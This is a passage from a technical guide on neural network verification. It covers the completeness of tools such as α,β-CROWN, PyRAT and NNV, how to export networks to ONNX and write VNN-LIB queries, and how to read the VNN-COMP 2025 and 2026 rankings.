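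A softmax after the last layer is usually harmless because it turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class stays the same. PyRAT removes this layer when the property doesn't depend on it. A softmax inside a transformer's attention layers can't be removed. Neither that softmax nor attention's multiplication of activations by one another is piecewise linear.

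A tool that loses its completeness guarantee on a network may still settle every instance in practice. Ladner and colleagues report that six tools settled all 72 instances of the VNN-COMP 2026 dist_shift benchmark, which used networks with both ReLUs and sigmoids.

### Splitting neurons to the end

On a piecewise linear network, neuron splitting is complete if the tool can keep splitting until no unstable neuron remains and then solves each remaining branch exactly. The exact solve is easy to overlook, and it must include the constraints that fix each neuron's state.

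In the two-neuron network from the previous section, take the branch where P is active and Q is inactive. It contains the inputs from −0.5 to 0, and the margin there is x + 0.6, with a minimum of 0.1. If the tool puts a multiplier β between 0 and 1 on the condition x + 0.5 ≥ 0, and leaves the multiplier for Q at zero, its bound over the whole box [−1, 1] is

0.5β − 0.4.

The bound is positive only when β exceeds 0.8, and it equals the true minimum at β = 1. If the gradient steps stop at β = 0.6, the bound is −0.1. No neuron is left to split, so the tool must keep optimising or pass the branch to a linear programming solver. Otherwise it returns "unknown" for a property that holds.

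Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete when it splits ReLU neurons. Their proof relies on gradient ascent converging once every neuron is split, but the method they describe takes "a few steps", so the theorem doesn't automatically cover a run with a fixed number of steps. A linear programming solver can make the search complete, at least in exact arithmetic, because for each fully split branch it either finds a point with the smallest margin or shows that the branch is empty.

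### Splitting the input

Input splitting has a different weakness. Suppose that the margin on [−1, 1] is

m(x) = ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x),

which is the distance from x to 1/3. If a tie counts as a violation, x = 1/3 is the only counterexample. A tool that keeps halving the box containing 1/3 cuts at 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and so on, and never at 1/3 itself. That box always has a lower bound of zero or less, so the tool cannot prove it safe, and an attack would have to hit a single point. In exact arithmetic the search can go on forever. Neuron splitting avoids the problem. In the branch x ≥ 1/3 the margin is x − 1/3, and a linear program finds the minimum at 1/3 immediately.

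A margin of exactly zero should be rare in a trained network, and input splitting settles the other cases if the error in its bounds vanishes as the boxes shrink. If the smallest margin is positive, the bounds on small enough boxes are positive too. If it is negative, the counterexamples fill a region with some volume, so a tool that tests a point in every box will eventually find one. This reasoning also holds for sigmoids, so input splitting may offer the strongest guarantee available for a small controller with smooth activations. It is impractical for images because they have too many inputs.

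Developers make different claims about input splitting. Agate, an unfinished tool that entered VNN-COMP 2026, combines it with interval bounds "for complete verification". *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* claims only that bounds on tiny boxes will "often be tight enough".

### The evidence for each tool

The completeness theorem for α,β-CROWN on ReLU networks applies when the tool splits on neurons and the optimization of its multipliers converges. On smaller networks, the tool can use a mixed-integer solver, which works on an exact encoding of the network and so doesn't depend on the multipliers. Some of the tool's competition runs required a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi, so an installation without one may lack this option. A user who relies on completeness should check what the chosen configuration does with a fully split branch that still has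 a negative bound.

PyRAT's developers claim completeness most explicitly. They call the tool complete for ReLU-based networks in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and again in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. Lemesle and colleagues say it is complete when branch and bound has unlimited time, but they support this with a single sentence and no proof. Their wording also covers input splitting, for which the claim does not hold when the margin is zero.

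When PyRAT's zonotopes have linear constraints, it computes their bounds by gradient ascent on multipliers, because its developers consider ordinary solvers unsafe against rounding errors. The final check then depends on whether the ascent converges, as in β-CROWN. PyRAT also protects against rounding errors only on a CPU, but it uses a GPU to split neurons on larger ReLU networks. So a GPU run can lose soundness with respect to real arithmetic, and therefore completeness. The 2026 description of PyRAT limits floating-point soundness to the CPU and no longer mentions completeness.

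nnenum's developers claim high performance on ReLU networks "without sacrificing completeness". Its exact star sets support the claim. NNV's exact mode works in the same way, but in the competition NNV uses it only "when possible", after approximations that are incomplete on their own.

NNV's conformal mode gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Conformal prediction runs the network on sampled inputs and uses the results to predict a set that will contain a new sample's output with a stated probability. This doesn't establish local robustness, because a guarantee that covers 99.9% of samples can miss a counterexample region that holds one input in a million. Users can recognize the conformal mode by its GPU use, since none of NNV's other methods use a GPU.

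The 2025 and 2026 competition reports contain no completeness claim for NeuralSAT or CORA. NeuralSAT would meet the conditions if it checked every full assignment of neuron states exactly. It uses Gurobi for linear programming, but its competition descriptions don't specify that check. Marabou entered neither competition. Tjeng and colleagues class its predecessor Reluplex as complete, and Marabou keeps Reluplex's combination of simplex and neuron splitting. It is reasonable to infer from that design that Marabou is complete on piecewise linear networks, though the newer parts of the tool need their own justification.

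| Tool and mode | Complete on ReLU networks? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, neuron splitting without an exact solver | Yes, if the multipliers converge | Proved by Wang and colleagues |
| α,β-CROWN, mixed-integer solver | Yes | Follows from the exact encoding |
| α,β-CROWN, input splitting | Not when the smallest margin is zero | Reasoning above; developers claim only "often" |
| PyRAT, neuron splitting | Yes | Claimed, without a proof |
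| PyRAT, input splitting | Not when the smallest margin is zero | Claimed without this exception |
| nnenum | Yes | Claimed; exact star sets support it |
| NNV, exact mode | Yes | Follows from exact star sets |
| NNV, approximate modes | No | Stated by the developers |
| NNV, conformal mode | No, and its unsat verdicts are not proofs | Stated by the developers |
| NeuralSAT | Unclear | Not stated in the competition reports |
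| CORA | Unclear | Not stated in the competition reports |
| Marabou | Probably | Inferred from its design |

A tool described as complete may still leave many instances unsolved within a time limit, as the sat_relu benchmark shows. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random logical formula with a known answer, and half of the formulas are unsatisfiable. Tools had about 100 seconds per instance. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a newer tool called Bright settled all 100. CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable cases, PyRAT proved 39, nnenum proved only three, and NNV proved none. SuperSimple, which is incomplete by design, proved 31, although the organisers counted 14 of its answers on this benchmark as incorrect.

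### Incomplete tools in the competition

The VNN-COMP rules don't require a tool to be complete, and they don't penalize an "unknown" answer. SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular-track instances in 2026, or 46%, without branching. It came ninth of thirteen, two places above nnenum. Without penalties for incorrect answers, nnenum's score would have risen from 489.3 to about 617, still below SuperSimple's 665.3.

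About two thirds of SuperSimple's results were counterexamples. It found 1,007, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but it produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The difference in proofs varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| malbeware (malware classifiers) | 120 | 121 |
| cora_2024 (fully connected image classifiers) | 21 | 25 |
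| acasxu_2023 (collision avoidance) | 54 | 139 |
| safenlp_2024 (sentence classifiers) | 161 | 418 |
| cifar100_2024 (residual image classifiers) | 0 | 127 |
| tinyimagenet_2024 (residual image classifiers) | 0 | 139 |
| challenging_certified_training_2026 (image classifiers trained for certification) | 0 | 27 |

SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, which may explain part of the difference on the larger networks. Even so, the malbeware result shows that some published benchmarks can be solved almost entirely without a complete verifier.

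SobolBox is a more serious case, because it bases its unsat verdicts on an output range that can be narrower than the true range and miss a violation. In 2026 the organisers credited it with 204 unsat results, because they count an unsat verdict as correct unless a tool produces a valid counterexample. On the cgan2026 benchmark, SobolBox received credit for nine unsat results, while no other tool proved more than eight, so at least one of the nine was not proved by any tool in the competition. Two of SobolBox's other answers on that benchmark were incorrect.

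### When completeness is worth paying for

If a sound incomplete tool returns unsat, its proof is as good as one from a complete verifier. A valid counterexample is conclusive whichever tool finds it. A user with a few specific queries can therefore try a fast incomplete method first and use branch and bound only for the queries it leaves undecided.

Completeness matters more when the goal is to measure a network's robustness. Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and found an exact error under perturbation of 9.74%. The best earlier method had shown only that it was at most 15.41%. For a network trained to be easy to certify, the exact error was 4.38% and the earlier upper bound was 5.82%. The bounds from incomplete methods were 5.7 and 1.4 percentage points too high, enough to distort a comparison between training methods. Each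 exact measurement took about ten hours on eight CPUs.

Finding the smallest harmful perturbation also requires a complete tool. Bisection needs a proof or a counterexample at every step to determine whether to raise or lower the radius, and an "unknown" result provides neither. Incomplete bounds can still certify some safe radius, although it may be far too small. On the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best incomplete bound in the ℓ∞ norm was less than half of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

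These advantages depend on the search finishing. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, with α,β-CROWN running for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided. The wider one had 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so even this long run doesn't establish which network is more robust.

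## Checking that a tool can read and run the network

A completeness theorem is useful only if the verifier can load the user's trained network. Most verifiers can't open a model in the native format of PyTorch, TensorFlow or MATLAB, so the user first exports it to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores a network's weights and its graph of basic operators. A second file specifies the property in VNN-LIB, the query language of VNN-COMP. The verifier takes both files and a time limit as input. If either file contains a mistake, the verifier can return a correct verdict about a network or region that the user didn't intend to check.

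### Writing the query

PyTorch has a built-in ONNX exporter, TensorFlow users usually use a separate converter, tf2onnx, and MATLAB has the function exportONNXNetwork. For newcomers, the VNN-COMP website lists a January 2026 tutorial with interactive demonstrations of how to create both files.

Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes whose scores are

y₀ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁) and y₁ = 0.05.

The input is (0.5, 0.2), the label is class 0 and ε is 0.1. In the form of VNN-LIB 1.0 that competition tools read, the robustness query is:

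```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.1))
(assert (<= X_1 0.3))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The variables X_0 and X_1 stand for the inputs, and Y_0 and Y_1 for the scores. Four assertions describe the ε-ball. A final assertion requires the rival class to score at least as high as the correct class, which makes an input a counterexample. The verifier looks for values that satisfy every assertion at once. No such values exist because y₀ is never below 0.1 on this box. The verifier therefore returns unsat, which means the network is robust on this box.

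A user who writes the desired property instead, with Y_0 greater than Y_1, gets the answer sat, and the verifier may return the original input as its "counterexample". With more than two classes, a subtler mistake is to write a separate assertion for each rival class. For ten classes, the output condition has to be a single assertion that joins nine comparisons with "or". Nine separate assertions would require all nine rivals to match or beat the correct class on the same input, so the verifier could answer unsat even if the network had many adversarial examples.

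α,β-CROWN's Python interface uses the opposite convention. In the examples in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the user passes a PyTorch model to the solver, states the output condition that should hold, and receives "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Anyone who moves a query between this interface and VNN-LIB must negate the output condition.

### What export can change

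An unsupported operator is the most visible failure. A verifier needs its own bounding rule for every operator in the graph, so it can reject a network that ordinary ONNX programs run without trouble. LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that to add an operator to their tool, Luna, a developer has to write a converter that extracts the operator's shapes, weights and attributes from the ONNX file, then a rule for interval bounds, then a linear relaxation. Their list of supported operators includes fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalisation, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction and a few operations that rearrange values, but not max pooling.

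Exporters can also introduce operators that the user never wrote. A line of PyTorch code that flattens an image may become several operators that compute the image's shape at run time. Agate's competition version, for example, couldn't handle operators whose output shape depends on the input. Using fixed shapes in the model code often avoids the problem. If the tool doesn't support max pooling, the user can rewrite it with ReLUs, using the identity from the previous section.

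Missing preprocessing is harder to notice because the verifier raises no error. Suppose that the two-input classifier was trained on normalised values

z = (x − 0.5)/0.25,

and that the normalisation sits in the data-loading code, outside the exported graph. The graph then computes ReLU(0.25z₀ − 0.25z₁) for class 0. The correct box for z₀ runs from −0.4 to 0.4 and the one for z₁ from −1.6 to −0.8. If the user keeps the bounds from the query above, the verifier examines a ball of radius 0.025 around the pixel values (0.625, 0.55). On that ball the score of class 0 falls as low as 0.025, below the rival's 0.05, so the verdict changes from unsat to sat. With other numbers, the same mistake could produce a proof for a network that isn't robust.

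A worked case with real networks appears in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. The ACAS Xu networks in MathWorks' example take raw inputs, while the VNN-COMP versions take normalised ones. Let m hold the means of the inputs and let R be the diagonal matrix of their ranges, so that x = Rz + m. The first layer then satisfies

Wx + b = (WR)z + (Wm + b),

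and the example replaces W with WR and b with Wm + b. It rescales the last layer in a similar way and normalises the input bounds to match.

The range is 60,261 feet for the distance to the other aircraft and 2π radians for each of the two angles. A radius of 0.01 on the normalised inputs therefore allows a change of about 603 feet in distance and 0.063 radians in each angle. A value of ε means little unless the paper also states its scale.

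The same example also changes the network's outputs. The original ACAS Xu networks recommend the action with the lowest score, but MathWorks multiplies the scores by −1, so comparisons between scores must be reversed.

Batch normalisation causes problems when a network is exported in training mode. In that mode, the layer computes a mean and variance from the current batch, so the score of one image depends on the other images in the batch. Switching the model to evaluation mode before export turns off dropout and makes batch normalisation use stored values, so the layer becomes linear. A single layer can then replace it and the fully connected layer before it. For example, if the fully connected layer computes 2x + 1, the stored mean is 3 and the stored standard deviation is 2, the two layers together compute x − 1. pyNeVer, another verification package, can make this replacement when batch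 normalisation follows a fully connected layer.

Numerical precision can change as well. Rounding a weight of 0.1 to 16 bits gives about 0.09998, and conversion to 8-bit integers can change weights much more. The compressed network that runs on a device therefore computes a slightly different function, and a proof for the 32-bit network doesn't automatically cover it.

The order of the inputs can also cause errors. TensorFlow usually stores an image's colour channels last, while PyTorch stores them first. A VNN-LIB 1.0 file lists the pixels as a single sequence, so changing the layout can attach bounds to the wrong pixels.

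### Comparing outputs before and after export

The user can catch most of these errors by comparing the outputs of the original model and the exported file on a few hundred inputs. The original runs in its own framework and the exported file in ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX networks. Some inputs should come from the test set and some from random points inside the ε-balls. Both runs should start from the raw data and follow the path that the verification query will use. If both start from normalised values, the comparison can't reveal that normalisation is missing from the graph.

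Comparing only the predicted classes can miss errors. In the two-input example, the original model gives class 0 a score of 0.3 at the input (0.5, 0.2), while the graph without normalisation gives it 0.075 for the same two numbers. Both scores exceed 0.05, so the predicted class is the same and the error shows only in the scores.

Scores still differ slightly after a correct export because programs add numbers in different orders. If each score changes by at most δ, the margin between two classes changes by at most 2δ. With δ = 0.00001, an input whose original margin exceeds 0.00002 keeps its class. Score differences around 0.01, a thousand times larger than δ, would suggest a conversion error.

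The verifier may convert the file again after loading it. α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch, and its developers maintain a fork of a library that turns ONNX files back into PyTorch models. Verified-Intelligence's *ONNX to PyTorch* lists among its limitations that batches of more than one input "could deliver unexpected results". A query with ε = 0 is a simple test of this last conversion. Each input's lower and upper bounds are then equal, so the verifier evaluates the network at a single point, and its output bounds should match the scores from ONNX Runtime. Running several such points in one batch would also test for the batching problem.

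Comparing the two files' scores at a few hundred points is usually enough to find missing normalisation, a network left in training mode or a wrong pixel order, because each of these errors changes the scores at almost every input. Agreement at those points doesn't prove that the files compute the same function.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

The query language was ambiguous until 2026. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar, and developers wrote parsers that accepted incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the old version covered only one network with one input and one output, could not specify numeric types, and did not precisely define the mathematical problem that a query represents. Researchers comparing two networks had to merge them into one ONNX file that nobody would deploy, and verify that file instead.

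In version 2.0, a query begins with its version number and then declares the network. The rest of the robustness query becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.3))

(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
```

The assertions still describe a counterexample, but the file now gives the shape and numeric type of each input and output. A verifier can reject the query if a declared shape differs from the network's. The verifier matches declared inputs to those in the ONNX file by position, not by name, so this check would miss two inputs of the same shape declared in the wrong order.

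A query that uses the type float32 is about the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, so their proofs may not hold there. Version 2.0 therefore has a type called real, and whoever uses it in a query explicitly accepts that risk. This is probably the most important change for the robustness of a single network.

Other additions support wider properties by letting a query constrain values inside a network, include several inputs and outputs, and refer to several networks. One declaration can mark two networks as identical, which helps prove that an output never falls when a certain input rises. Another marks two networks as having the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after compression to lower precision. A user could then check whether their outputs stay close throughout a region. These declarations also let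 the verifier reuse bounds from one network for the other.

The meaning of a query still depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to an abstract description of a network format, so that a new release of ONNX doesn't require a new version of VNN-LIB. The ONNX file includes the version of its operator definitions (the opset version). Roy and colleagues recommend recording the ONNX version along with the VNN-LIB version.

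Tool support for version 2.0 is broad but incomplete. All 24 regular-track benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back to version 1.0 when they met an unknown construct. Four extended-track benchmarks existed only in version 2.0. According to their developers, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v entered all four, and CORA entered two. NeuralSAT, NNV, nnenum and Bright entered none.

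The organisers want to move fully to VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027, but a user with an ordinary robustness query may still want a copy of it in version 1.0 for older tools. Official parsers exist for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. The version numbers of the VNN-LIB package for Python can be confusing, since its 1.0 releases read VNN-LIB 2.0 and release 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0. The package can also convert a query to the form that earlier competitions used.

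### Layers, hardware and licences

The first nine tools in the table below entered VNN-COMP 2026, so they read ONNX and some version of VNN-LIB. Marabou also reads both formats. The table is based mainly on the developers' descriptions in Ladner and colleagues. Where a description doesn't list the supported layers, the benchmarks that the tool entered are the best available guide, though a tool can enter a benchmark without solving it.

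| Tool | Network input | Layers and activations | Hardware | External licences | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ONNX, PyTorch | Fully connected, convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, pooling | CPU or GPU | Gurobi for some queries | Active; the main version is separate from the competition version |
| Vibecheck | ONNX | No list; entered every 2026 benchmark | GPU | Conflicting entries: none or Gurobi | Two months of development before the 2026 entry |
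| PyRAT | ONNX | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor | CPU or GPU | CEA's closed-source licence, free for academic research | Active; gained VNN-LIB 2.0 support in 2026 |
| NeuralSAT | ONNX | No list; entered the whole regular track | GPU | Gurobi | Competition entries every year since 2023 |
| NNV | ONNX, MATLAB | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, segmentation and graph networks | CPU; GPU only for the conformal mode | MATLAB | Active; third major version in 2026 |
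| n2v | ONNX, PyTorch | No list; entered every 2026 benchmark | CPU or GPU | None | First competition entry in 2026 |
| CORA | ONNX, MATLAB | Entered fully connected, convolutional and residual benchmarks | GPU | MATLAB | Active; 2026 entry |
| nnenum | ONNX | ReLU networks with linear layers; some residual connections | CPU | None required; Gurobi optional | 2026 version reduces memory use |
| Bright | ONNX | Fully connected and convolutional, with ReLU | CPU or GPU | Conflicting entries: none or Gurobi | Still under development |
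| Marabou | ONNX | ReLU and other piecewise linear layers | CPU | None required; Gurobi optional | No entry in 2025 or 2026 |

The 2026 competition report has conflicting entries on external licences for Vibecheck and Bright. Its summary table lists none for either tool, but the developers' descriptions list Gurobi for both. The descriptions are more plausible, because Vibecheck uses mixed-integer programming and Bright can hand parts of a query to a mixed-integer solver. It is unclear from either entry whether the tools still work without Gurobi, perhaps with fewer methods. A trial installation on a machine without a Gurobi licence would show this.

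"Supports convolutional networks" is also too coarse a description to base a final choice on. Bright's developers mention only fully connected and convolutional networks, but they entered it in two benchmarks with residual classifiers, so it presumably handles the additions in shortcut connections. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer claim that NeuralSAT supports a "wide-range" of architectures and activation functions, but a user can't tell from that whether a particular operator will load. The quickest way to check is to run the exported network with a very small ε and a short time limit.

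### How the framework narrows the choice

Until recently, NNV or CORA was the natural choice for a team working in MATLAB. Since release R2026a, MathWorks has offered an interface to α,β-CROWN that verifies ONNX and PyTorch models from MATLAB. In the ACAS Xu example, the user exports the network to ONNX and calls one function with the lower and upper input bounds, the label and the number of classes, so a robustness query needs no VNN-LIB file. The interface runs on a CPU or, with a Parallel Computing Toolbox licence, on a GPU.

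Users of the interface still have to configure the verifier. The example sets 17 options, following a configuration that α,β-CROWN's developers wrote for the ACAS Xu benchmark in 2023. One option turns on input splitting, and a user would have to change that setting for an image classifier.

n2v offers Python users much of what NNV offers in MATLAB. The same group at Vanderbilt University develops both tools. n2v has exact and approximate star sets, works with PyTorch, and solves its linear programs with HiGHS, an open-source solver. Like NNV, it also has a conformal mode, whose unsat verdicts are not proofs. In 2026, n2v came eighth and NNV fifth, and the new tool does not yet replace everything in the old one. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe additions to NNV for video, graph neural networks, changes to a network's weights and fairness properties. Someone who needs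 only local robustness may never use them.

Luna is for people who build verifiers in languages other than Python. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with auto_LiRPA, a Python library that takes extra start-up time and engineering work to call from C++ or MATLAB. Luna implements interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN in C++, and developers can also call it from Python or the command line. On the VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks that Luna supports, LeCates and Wu found that its bounds were comparable to or tighter than auto_LiRPA's and that it ran faster overall. Luna has no branch and bound, so it is an incomplete verifier on its own.

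Tools can also require incompatible Python versions. auto_LiRPA requires Python 3.11 or later, while DNNV, a package that installs and runs several verifiers including Marabou and nnenum, requires a version below 3.10. A study that uses both needs separate environments.

The effect of a "PyTorch only" rule depends on what it covers. If it covers the trained model, it removes no tool in the table, because PyTorch exports to ONNX. If the verifier has to accept a PyTorch model without export, only α,β-CROWN and n2v have documented support. If the whole installation has to run on PyTorch, the rule excludes NNV and CORA, which need MATLAB, and Bright, which uses JAX, a different Python library. When a paper's stated reason for using α,β-CROWN is that its model was in PyTorch, that is a reason of convenience and doesn't show that other verifiers were unsuitable.

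A "no commercial licence" rule removes far more tools. NNV and CORA need MATLAB, and NeuralSAT needs Gurobi. PyRAT's licence is free only for academic research, so a company would need other terms. These four tools took third to sixth place in 2026, and the rule may also exclude Vibecheck, which came second. n2v, nnenum and Marabou remain. α,β-CROWN also remains, but without its Gurobi-based methods, which include the exact mixed-integer solver.

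A university group may only need to avoid paying for software. Gurobi offers free academic licences, so NeuralSAT would no longer be excluded, and Vibecheck and Bright would no longer be in doubt. PyRAT could also be used under its own academic licence. Which tools are still excluded then depends mostly on whether the university already has MATLAB.

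## Reading the competition rankings

Several tools will usually pass the checks on completeness and file format. Researchers often justify their choice among these by citing VNN-COMP rank, which is based on a total score over many kinds of problem. The organisers also publish results for each benchmark, which are more useful than the total for judging local robustness verification.

### How the score works

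An instance is one network with one property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it sets the time limits. The rules given by Ladner and colleagues cap the total for each benchmark at six hours, so a proposer can offer six instances of one hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this cap, with totals of 15 and 11.5 hours.

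The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon servers. Each team chooses one of three machines of equivalent cost. One has 64 virtual CPU cores and no GPU, and the other two combine a GPU with 8 or 32 cores. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on the machine with 32 cores and a 24 GB GPU, and the other three ran on the machine without a GPU. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start and adjust its time limits to compensate.

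A tool earns 10 points for each correct verdict, whether unsat or sat, and loses 150 for each incorrect one. It earns nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest points any tool earned there, and multiply by 100. Tools with negative points score 0. A tool's total is the sum of its benchmark scores.

In an invented benchmark with 60 instances, tool A solves 50 and makes no errors, so it earns 500 points. Tool B solves 55 and gets one other instance wrong, so it earns 550 − 150 = 400. If no other tool does better than A, A scores 100 and B scores 80, although B solved more instances. B would need 65 correct verdicts to match A, but the benchmark has only 60 instances.

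Something similar happened in 2026 on soundnessbench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances and got the last one wrong, which gave it 440 points and a score of 83.0. Vibecheck solved only 53 but made no errors, and scored 100.

The division gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it contains. In 2026 the safenlp benchmark had 1,080 instances and cersyve had 12. The best tools solved all of them, so one instance was worth about 0.09 points of the final score on safenlp and 8.3 on cersyve. Errors also lower the score more on small benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 CORA solved 11 of the 12 cersyve instances, got the other one wrong and scored 0.

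A tool's score also depends on which other tools enter. On vit, a benchmark of small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 instances in 2025 and 123 in 2026. Its score fell from 100 to 61.5 because a new entrant, ACT from the University of New South Wales, received credit for all 200.

Speed affects a tool's score only if the tool runs out of time. Earlier competitions gave a bonus for fast answers, but the organisers dropped it in 2025. On one instance of the 2026 tllverifybench benchmark, α,β-CROWN took 7.5 seconds and CORA took 441 seconds, and both earned 10 points.

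### The results of 2025 and 2026

The teams that enter tools also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it. A benchmark with fewer votes, but at least one, goes into the extended track. A tool that did best on every regular-track benchmark would have scored 1,600 in 2025, when there were 16 benchmarks, and 2,400 in 2026, when there were 24.

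The last column of the table covers only the 2026 benchmarks that were also in the regular track in 2025, some of them in updated versions. It was recalculated from the published benchmark scores.

| Tool | 2025 score (share of maximum) | 2026 score (share of maximum) | 2026 share on the 16 benchmarks of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 (97.9%) | 2,344.0 (97.7%) | 98.9% |
| Vibecheck | Did not enter | 2,278.6 (94.9%) | 99.5% |
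| PyRAT | 1,228.4 (76.8%) | 1,813.6 (75.6%) | 89.2% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 (89.4%) | 1,725.5 (71.9%) | 81.3% |
| NNV | 796.4 (49.8%) | 1,149.5 (47.9%) | 65.9% |
| CORA | 987.2 (61.7%) | 1,055.5 (44.0%) | 66.0% |
| Bright | Did not enter | 1,000.5 (41.7%) | 58.3% |
| n2v | Did not enter | 984.5 (41.0%) | 57.1% |
| SuperSimple | Did not enter | 665.3 (27.7%) | 34.7% |
| ACT | Did not enter | 650.3 (27.1%) | 28.8% |
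| nnenum | 740.3 (46.3%) | 489.3 (20.4%) | 30.6% |
| SobolBox | 593.3 (37.1%) | 450.8 (18.8%) | 27.9% |
| Agate | Did not enter | 0 (0%) | 0% |

α,β-CROWN has won every competition since 2021. It also won the extended track in 2026 with the maximum of 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

The share of the maximum score is a fairer basis for comparing years than the raw score, but it can still mislead when the benchmarks change. CORA's share rose to 66.0% on the sixteen benchmarks common to both years, but its overall share fell from 61.7% to 44.0% because it scored nothing on the eight benchmarks new to the regular track. Seven of these had been in the extended track in 2025, and one was entirely new.

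Those eight benchmarks also decided first place. On the other sixteen, Vibecheck scored 1,592.3 and α,β-CROWN 1,582.5. Without its single error on soundnessbench, α,β-CROWN would have led on those sixteen by about 1,599 to 1,582.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track by 65 points over Vibecheck, and 39 of those points came from the traffic_signs_recognition benchmark. Its networks have binary weights and activations, unlike ordinary ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, while no tool produced a proof. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that α,β-CROWN is better than Vibecheck for an ordinary classifier. Both tools' lead over the rest is much more secure, since Vibecheck finished 465 points ahead of PyRAT.

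Third place was also close. NeuralSAT scored 0 on safenlp and soundnessbench because of incorrect verdicts. Without those penalties, it would have finished about 50 points ahead of PyRAT.

A better result on a benchmark of the same name doesn't necessarily mean that the tool has improved. VNN-COMP asks proposers for benchmarks that generate instances from a random seed, so the instances can differ from year to year. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for 2025 and 2026, yet the number of instances it solved rose from 112 to 137 on cifar100 and fell from 153 to 136 on tinyimagenet. Unless one of the listings is a mistake, the instances or the settings must explain these changes. In both years, the organisers listed scored benchmarks for tracking progress as an idea for the future.

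### How much of the total concerns local robustness

Only six of the 24 benchmarks test whether small changes to the pixels can alter an image classifier's predicted class, which is the standard robustness question for these networks. The following table groups the benchmarks roughly by what they test and adds up the scores of the top four tools.

| What the benchmarks test | Benchmarks | Maximum | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
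|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers under pixel changes | cifar100, tinyimagenet, cora, vit, vggnet16, challenging_certified_training | 600 | 560.9 | 530.0 | 395.3 | 428.7 |
| Other kinds of robustness | dist_shift, malbeware, metaroom, relusplitter, safenlp, traffic_signs_recognition, yolo | 700 | 700.0 | 656.8 | 550.1 | 485.3 |
| Control of aircraft and other systems | acasxu, cersyve, linearizenn, lsnc_relu | 400 | 400.0 | 400.0 | 301.7 | 298.4 |
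| Databases, power grids, aircraft maintenance | nn4sys, ml4acopf, collins_rul_cnn | 300 | 300.0 | 291.9 | 242.8 | 233.0 |
| Image generation | cgan | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| Artificial tests for verifiers | sat_relu, soundnessbench, tllverifybench | 300 | 283.0 | 300.0 | 228.6 | 200.0 |

Some of these questions are very different from local robustness. One nn4sys task is to check whether a network that replaces a database index keeps its prediction error within bounds. The ml4acopf networks predict settings for a power grid, and the verifier checks whether those settings could violate the grid's limits by more than a tolerance. In cersyve, a safety property has to hold for every state that a controlled system can reach, not just in a small ball around one input.

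The benchmarks also differ greatly in their number of inputs. Six of them (acasxu, cersyve, cgan, linearizenn, lsnc_relu and tllverifybench) have networks with at most six effective inputs, few enough for input splitting. The image classifiers in the first row have between 784 and about 150,000 inputs. A good result on those six benchmarks therefore poorly predicts performance on images.

Anyone repeating this calculation should identify the regular track from the statistics table in Ladner and colleagues, because their overview of applications lists seven benchmarks, including vit and vggnet16, as "extended" even though they counted towards the regular total.

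### The order on image classifiers

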